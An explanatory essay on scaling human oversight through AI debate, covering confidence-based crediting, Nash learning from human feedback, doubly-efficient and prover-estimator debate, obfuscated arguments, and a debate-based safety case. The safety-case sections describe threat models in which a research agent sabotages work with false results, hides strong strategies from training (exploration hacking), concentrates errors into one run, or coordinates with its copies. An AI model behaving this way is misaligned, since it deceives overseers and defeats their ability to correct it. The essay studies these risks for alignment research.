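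Crediting Alice's first statement with the immediate gain of 20 points would reward claims that sound good until Bob refutes them. A better rule credits each statement with the change from the judge's confidence just before it to the final value. Alice's first statement then earns 15 points (50% to 65%) and her second earns 25 (40% to 65%). Bob's reply earns 5, because the judge's confidence in Alice was 70% before it and 65% at the end. If the judge pauses for ten seconds to give each number, the pauses add half a minute to a debate with three statements. But a judge who has to commit to a number early may become reluctant to change it.

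Judging each statement separately is harder. Irving and colleagues describe a version of debate in which a new pair of agents speaks at each step, and the judge decides which of the two did better. The agent that speaks seventh then has no reason to defend a lie by the one that spoke second. But the judge must give reliable verdicts on the middle of a debate, and Irving and colleagues doubt people can do this. Games with more than two players are also harder to solve.

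Each mark may not need to be very reliable. If a judge picks the right overall winner 75% of the time, ten separate marks carry more information than that one verdict as long as each mark is right more than about 58% of the time. If marking takes the judge twice as long, the threshold rises to about 61%. These figures assume independent errors, but a judge who misunderstands the topic will probably get several marks wrong together.

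A written reason shows a developer what decided the verdict, such as a quotation the judge didn't trust, and can reveal that the judge misunderstood the question. Writing 50 words might take two minutes, adding 13% to the judge's time. Asghari and colleagues suggest having an AI write the reason and a person check it, and they mention debate as an example of such assistance. Checking is quicker than writing, but a judge may approve a plausible reason that had nothing to do with their decision.

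### When preferences go in circles

RLHF normally gives each answer its own score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model instead. It reads two answers, $y$ and $y'$, to a prompt $x$ and estimates $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$. Swapping the answers gives the remaining probability:

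$$\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x) = 1 - \mathcal{P}(y' \succ y \mid x)$$

Each policy produces a mixture of answers, so one policy's preference over another is the average over the answers they give. The aim is to find the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

which does as well as possible against the opponent that people would most prefer to it. This is a zero-sum game between two policies, apart from a constant, and both players using $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium.

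This approach can represent preferences that go in circles. Suppose a third of judges rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The table shows how often the answer in each row wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
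| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, winning two times in three requires a lead of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The scores would therefore have to satisfy

$$r_A - r_B = 0.69, \qquad r_B - r_C = 0.69, \qquad r_C - r_A = 0.69$$

Adding the three equations gives 0 on the left and 2.08 on the right, so no scores satisfy all three. The reward model does best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair.

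At the equilibrium, the policy gives each answer a third of the time. Any answer then wins against it with probability $\tfrac13(\tfrac12 + \tfrac23 + \tfrac13) = \tfrac12$, so no opponent can win more than half the time. A policy that always gives A would lose to C two times in three.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also represents a divided population more fairly. If the three groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of judges, A gets a slightly higher score than the others, and a policy that maximises the score always answers A. The equilibrium changes only slightly, to 34% A, 32% B and 34% C. Such a mix is attractive for matters of taste, but on a factual question the policy could sometimes give a false answer.

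Ordinary self-play can chase such a cycle indefinitely, moving from A to C to B and back to A. Munos and colleagues prevent this with Nash-MD, in which the opponent is a mixture of the current policy $\pi_t$ and the starting policy $\mu$:

$$\pi_t^\mu(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^\mu(y)\,e^{\eta\,\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t^\mu)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\tau$ controls the pull towards the starting policy. Suppose $\eta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.25$, the starting policy gives A, B and C equally often, and the current policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. The opponent then gives A about 70% of the time. Against this opponent, C wins 59% of the time, A 50% and B 41%. After the update, the policy gives A 70.3% of the time, B 13.5% and C 16.2%.

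With a suitable schedule of learning rates, the KL divergence from the equilibrium after $T$ updates is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. The equilibrium is that of a modified game that penalises departing from the starting policy. This bound assumes exact preference probabilities at every update, so it doesn't determine how many human verdicts training needs.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on writing summaries. A learned preference model supplied the rewards during training, and another language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the results. The version of Nash-MD whose mixture had the smallest share of the starting policy beat an RLHF policy in 59.8% of comparisons. Against the same RLHF policy, plain self-play won 48.9%, and a policy trained only against the fixed starting policy won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues caution that this isn't a fair test against RLHF, because the preference model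 and the reward model may differ in quality. The more useful finding is that training against a mixed opponent worked better than training against either a current copy or a fixed one.

The method might need fewer human verdicts when training has several rounds. A reward model's scores depend partly on which answers people compared, so they can become misleading as the policy changes. A preference model instead predicts how often people prefer one particular answer to another, which doesn't depend on the policy. Munos and colleagues therefore expect that developers can keep the preference model and add new verdicts to it, instead of training a new one each round. But a preference model trained on limited data can still be wrong about unfamiliar answers.

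Self-play preference optimisation, which Swamy and others introduced in 2024, samples several answers from one policy and rewards each by the share of comparisons it wins against the others. Their experiments used simulated control tasks and simulated preferences. Wu and others developed a related method for language models that year, with verdicts from PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 verdicts. If a person had to read a debate for each verdict, at 15 minutes each, the 28 verdicts would take seven hours, so this approach depends on a judge model that takes little compute to run.

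### Which savings would carry over to debate?

Scores and confidence are the most likely to stay useful as the debaters change, because their benefit depends on the judge. But not every project would gain from adding them. Arnesen and colleagues already used confidence in their debate training, so their total of 20,032 verdicts reflects the resulting reduction in verdicts needed.

Nash learning would probably save fewer verdicts, because debate is already a zero-sum game whose judge reads both sides together. In the experiments by Munos and colleagues, the two players answer the same prompt separately, whereas debaters respond to each other. Munos and colleagues also mention MTPO, a related method for conversations with several turns. Its guaranteed speed depends on the lowest probability that the starting policy gives to any possible response, which is extremely small for long statements.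 The mixed opponent could still be useful in debate, since it might preserve some practice against old tactics, including lies, without the need to store a pool of earlier debaters.

Choosing which debates humans judge should also help, though probably by less than a factor of ten. Debate training that regularly collects new verdicts already gets part of the benefit that Asghari and colleagues measured. AERO's saving of about half is a better guide because online DPO also uses fresh comparisons. With that saving, training like that of Arnesen and colleagues would need about 10,000 verdicts, or 2,500 hours. However, both experiments used single answers, and Asghari and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations for future work. Self-play also produces many close debates, and AERO could exclude much of this data because it discards comparisons whose outcome is too uncertain, roughly those with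 probabilities between 29% and 71%. AERO worked almost as well without this filter, so a developer could leave it out.

Selection could become more useful as both debaters change. When a new kind of argument appears, the ensemble members' predictions may differ, and the developer can send those debates to people. But debaters benefit most from arguments that every member wrongly scores as winning. The 100 members in the experiment by Asghari and colleagues share most of their network, so they may share many of its weaknesses. Because their predictions would agree on such a debate, AERO would label it without a person and reward the winning trick. People therefore need to judge some debates chosen at random, which also give a fair estimate of how often the reward model is wrong. Even if selection cut the number of human verdicts by a factor of ten, a run as long as AlphaGo Zero's shorter one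 would still need 490,000 of them, which would take more than 120,000 hours.

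## Can the debate be designed so that the human checks less of it?

Reward models, AI judges and careful selection all reduce the number of debates that people judge. A developer can also give people less to check in each debate. If a verdict took one minute instead of 15, the 490,000 human verdicts in the last example would take about 8,200 hours instead of more than 120,000. To save this much time, the debate has to narrow a large question to a small one that a person can answer quickly and whose answer settles the large one.

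### One path through the tree

The full case for an answer is a tree of claims, objections and replies, and a debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues illustrate how much this can save with the problem of counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes up to one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499:

1. Alice also states how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If she correctly answers 41,538, her total implies 36,961 in the upper half, which is one too many.
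2. Bob points to the half where he thinks her count is wrong, in this case the upper one.
3. Alice splits that half again, and Bob again chooses a part to challenge.
4. After about 20 rounds, the range contains a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

If Alice gives a false total for the number of primes, her count for at least one half of the range must also be false, so Bob always has something to challenge. If she tells the truth, no challenge of his can win. The judge only has to add a few numbers and check whether one number is prime. Counting the primes up to $10^{30}$ would take about 100 rounds. Debaters can shorten any long chain of reasoning in the same way, by stating the conclusion reached halfway and then arguing about one half.

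Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to estimate how far this could go. They replace the judge with a fast algorithm $H$ that outputs 1 if Alice should win. If Alice makes one statement $x$ about a question $q$ and nobody replies, she can win whenever

$$\exists x\; H(q, x) = 1$$

This covers the class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check. If Bob can reply with $y$, Alice needs a statement that survives every reply:

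$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of statements can grow in proportion to some power of the question's length, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however many steps it takes. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy because they don't expect machine learning to solve all such problems.

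The result also sets no limit on how much computing the debaters use. In the prime example, Bob can choose the right half only if he knows how many primes each half contains. Counting the primes up to $10^{30}$ would take on the order of $10^{15}$ steps with the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite. So even when the judge has almost nothing to check, the honest debater may need more computation than any real system could manage.

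### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras look for debates in which an honest debater needs little more computing than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing. They also want the number of questions people must answer to stay the same as the problem gets larger.

"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" represents a task as a procedure with $T$ steps, such as instructions for reviewing research. Some steps are mechanical, while others need human judgement, which the paper models as an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions about short texts. In the simplest version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. One debater, Alice, writes out every step, and the other, Bob, names one he believes is wrong. He can find an error by carrying out the procedure himself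 and comparing his steps with hers. The verifier checks only the step Bob names, which takes at most one question to a person, whether the procedure has 100 steps or a million. An honest debater's computing time grows as $T \log T$.

Real people disagree with each other, so the main theorem uses a random oracle, which amounts to picking a person at random and asking them. The paper's example is a review of whether caffeine improves students' learning, with an instruction to leave out studies that have clear methodological flaws. With some invented numbers, the debate about one study would go as follows:

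1. Alice states that 75% of people would call the study clearly flawed.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, say 0.62 and 0.55. They add the numbers and drop the whole part, which leaves 0.17.
3. Since 0.17 is below 0.75, the review treats the study as flawed and leaves it out. This has the same effect as asking one random person, if Alice's 75% is right. Neither debater can steer the result, because one honest random number is enough to make the sum random.
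4. Bob can let the review continue or stop it. He thinks only 30% of people would call the study flawed, so he stops it.
5. The verifier asks real people about this study. Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

If Bob never stops the review, its conclusion decides the winner without a human judge. This would probably be rare in training. Once Alice's review has reached the conclusion she wants, Bob will lose unless he stops it, so he might as well try.

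Small errors in many steps could still add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore assumes a limit on how sensitive the procedure is to changes in human answers:

$$\text{change in } P(\text{conclusion is yes}) < K \times \text{largest change in } P(\text{a person says yes})$$

The number of human answers needed then grows as $K^2$ and doesn't depend on the number of steps, $T$. If the conclusion depends on the average of many judgements, $K$ is about 1. If it depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, one changed answer reverses it, and $K$ can be as large as $T$. The method saves human effort only if $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{T}$.

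A constant can still be very large. In the printed version of the protocol, the number of people the verifier asks is

$$r = 192\,(150K)^2 \ln 100$$

which is about 20 million for $K = 1$, because the verifier tests Alice's percentage to within a fraction of a point. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. That version has different constants, and they recommend trusting those over the printed ones. The guarantee is also modest. The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, so a developer who wanted 95% reliability would have to repeat the debate about 65 times and take the majority result.

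A practical version could be less strict. Estimating a percentage to within 10 points takes about 96 people, and with $K = 1$, errors of that size would change the probability of the conclusion by less than 10 points. But if each person needed five minutes to assess the caffeine study, the estimate would take eight hours in total, 32 times as long as an ordinary 15-minute verdict on a whole debate.

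Training can use fewer people per debate, because random errors average out over many debates. For instance, Bob could state his own percentage, and the developer could ask a single person and give Alice the reward

$$(b - z)^2 - (a - z)^2$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob stated, and $z$ is 1 if the person says yes and 0 if not. Bob receives the opposite. With estimates of 75% and 30%, Alice gains 0.43 if the person says yes and loses 0.47 if the person says no. If 34% of people would say yes, she loses 0.17 on average, so training favours Bob's more accurate estimate. The theorem doesn't cover this variation, but it would bring the human work down to five minutes per debate.

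### Constant per debate, but not for training

The limit that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove applies to each debate, so the human time needed for training still grows with the number of debates. If every verdict took one minute, the 20,032 verdicts in the debate training by Arnesen and colleagues would take about 330 hours instead of 5,000. A run with as many debates as AlphaGo Zero's shorter run had games would still take about 82,000 hours. A quick answer to a small question also carries at most one bit, as does a verdict on a long debate.

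The theorem shows that an honest debater has a computationally feasible strategy that wins more often than not, but it doesn't put an upper limit on how many games a neural network needs to learn that strategy. A developer would have to find that number by experiment, as with any other form of debate.

Its assumptions also limit which questions it covers. People must be able, in principle, to verify the whole procedure by reading every step, however long that takes. The debaters must also predict human answers accurately, because the honest debater relies on these predictions to choose its steps and to notice the other's mistakes.

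Human answers also define what counts as correct. If 80% of people would overlook a study's flaw, an honest Alice has to state that only 20% would call it flawed, and the review will probably include the study. The random oracle therefore accounts for disagreement among people but not for mistakes most of them share. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate can still work if the oracle is wrong about some questions.

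### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a more serious obstacle, the obfuscated argument, which had come up in experiments with human debaters. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to say which step is wrong.

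Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal any factors, and finding them could take longer than the age of the universe. Alice argues that the number has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but not which one, so he has to guess. Alice then splits the half he picks in the same way. It takes about 1,000 rounds to reach a single number, and after 20 rounds the chance that Bob's range still contains a particular factor is about one in a million, so Alice almost always wins with a false claim.

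In this case the judge could run the fast test too. The problem is harder when Bob's evidence is something a person can't check, such as a sense for faulty proofs acquired from millions of examples. The judge can't believe Bob whenever he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because he could say this about every long argument, including the correct ones. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring that the honest debater be able to carry out the whole procedure. This excludes arguments that depend on listing every possible factor of a 600-digit number, which would take far too long.

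It is unclear how often obfuscated arguments would occur in practice. In an online comment, Irving writes that later experiments on supervising AI systems have been too underpowered to detect the problem, and that he hopes for more experiments with people and for datasets built to test for it. His criticism also applies to the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic had at most 150 words to attack a solution. They show that short criticism can help with competition mathematics, but they don't test what happens when an argument has a thousand steps and the critic can't find the faulty one.

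### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and others proposed a new form of debate in 2025 to address this problem. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, states how probable each claim is, so he no longer has to name the false one. Alice can dispute his estimates, and the debate continues with a claim they disagree about.

Suppose Alice's argument rests on 1,000 claims that must all be true, and neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob gives each a probability of 99.9%. If he treats them as independent, the probability of the conclusion is

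$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

and at 99% each it would be practically zero. Alice can't gain much by disputing an estimate, because each one is nearly right and she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Hiding a flaw from both sides therefore no longer wins the debate.

However, Bob can respond in the same way to an honest argument. If all 1,000 claims are true, he can still give each a probability of 99.9% and cast doubt on the conclusion, and Alice can correct any single estimate by only a tenth of a percentage point. The method therefore needs the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims don't change the conclusion. An argument that rests on the average of 1,000 claims is stable, because Bob's doubts would lower that average by only 0.1 percentage points, but a proof that fails if any one line is wrong is not stable.

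In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explain that this form of debate gives no answer when stability fails, which would make it safe but not very useful. They don't yet know how to show that stability holds for the questions developers care about. Irving adds that Alice must know how to answer the claims correctly, a condition he calls A-provability. Buhl and colleagues are also unsure whether debaters can play this game with a practical amount of computing.

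A judge who sees only a small part of the argument may also miss a word that changes meaning between claims. Alice might use "significant" to mean "unlikely to be due to chance" in one claim and "large enough to matter" in another. Each claim could be true on its own, so a person who saw only one of them would have no reason to object. Cross-examination can expose such inconsistencies by putting questions to separate copies of the debater, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Buhl and colleagues hope a future design can combine the two.

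### What a deployed system would need

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will not cause serious harm where it is going to be used. Buhl and colleagues, who wrote theirs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper, which replaces one or two weeks of human labour. The company then resets the datacentre. The argument depends on four claims:

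1. Debate training has brought the agent close to the best possible play.
2. An agent that plays this well is wrong in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. After deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit $\varepsilon$.
4. An agent with this error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

People can't check most of the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary process that follows every path in the tree of arguments and has a judge decide each one. If that process would give true answers, and the debate gives nearly the same answers, the debate's answers should be true as well.

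The judge in this argument is a model that simulates human judgement, so the safety case needs evidence that people don't err too much in any one direction and that the model copies them faithfully. Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates to measure people's systematic errors, using questions with known answers where possible, but they don't know how low these errors have to be. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. Better tools for the judges might help, and so might letting debaters block claims that people tend to misjudge.

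Training can fail even with good judging if the agent holds back. In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain strategies, such as giving a strong counterargument it is concealing from people, so that training can't reinforce them. The safety case therefore requires exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the agent hasn't passed up large rewards. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her; if her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. Nobody has a reliable way to get this evidence yet, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap.

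Training also has to continue after deployment, because the agent will meet new situations and may behave differently once it is in use. Further debates evaluate each of its actions, and the company retrains it after every $k$ steps. Over $T$ decisions, the total harm compared with a perfectly honest system would then grow no faster than

$$\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T$$

apart from a constant factor, where $\rho$ is the most harm that a single decision can do. Dividing by $T$ gives the average harm per decision, $\rho k/\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon'$. The part that depends on retraining shrinks as the system makes more decisions, but the part caused by the remaining errors, $\rho\,\varepsilon'$, does not. Retraining can't correct mistakes that the judge doesn't recognise.

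### How many answers people would have to check

Buhl and colleagues give no figures for $\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon'$, and no number of human verdicts. They expect a proof to provide the limit on errors, given good judging. Even so, a developer would probably want to test the limit on questions whose answers experts can establish. If people check $n$ randomly chosen answers and find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below $\varepsilon$ when

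$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n \le 0.05$$

which requires $n$ to be about $3/\varepsilon$. The table uses the earlier figures of 15 minutes and $5 per check.

| Error rate to rule out | Answers checked, with no errors found | Human hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 75 | $1,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 750 | $15,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 7,500 | $150,000 |

These numbers are low compared with the cost of training, but they are minimums. If the checkers notice only half of the errors, the limits in the first column double. The agent in the safety case also does tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days of work, which nobody can check in 15 minutes. Since the system keeps training, the company would have to repeat the test. Repeating it every month for the 0.1% limit would take 9,000 hours a year.

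The error rate a company can accept depends on how many bad actions it takes to do serious harm. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in one run with an error rate of 0.1%, which is 10 errors on average, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about 1 in 4 million. But a scheming agent wouldn't err at random. Over 100 runs, the same error rate allows 1,000 bad actions, and the agent could save them all for one run. Buhl and colleagues therefore reset the datacentre between runs to make coordination harder, but they acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

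They also propose extra checks on the finished paper. A version of the model trained for this purpose debates it $n$ times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper passes one debate 10% of the time, it passes three independent debates 0.1% of the time. A true paper that passes each debate 95% of the time passes all three 86% of the time. As with repeated votes from an AI judge, this doesn't help against a paper that exploits a consistent weakness.

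### Irving and Yudkowsky

Researchers disagree about whether limited human judgement can steer systems much more capable than people. In August 2026 Irving debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long argued that alignment is extremely difficult. Yudkowsky began by saying he expects superalignment, the alignment of systems smarter than people, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors" (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

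In the safety case, Buhl, Irving and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. They concede that current techniques don't support a strong argument for safety, but they treat the gaps as research problems on which gradual progress is possible. They also assume that the system is only slightly superhuman and that a few bad actions can't do great harm. They hope that such a system could do the alignment research needed for stronger systems, where a single mistake might be catastrophic and retraining would come too late.

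Yudkowsky's opening claim is about institutions, and the safety case relies on one, the company, to keep retraining the agent and to reset the datacentre after every run, preferably with outsiders confirming that it does both. A proof that a few human checks are enough gives no protection if the company skips those checks to save time.
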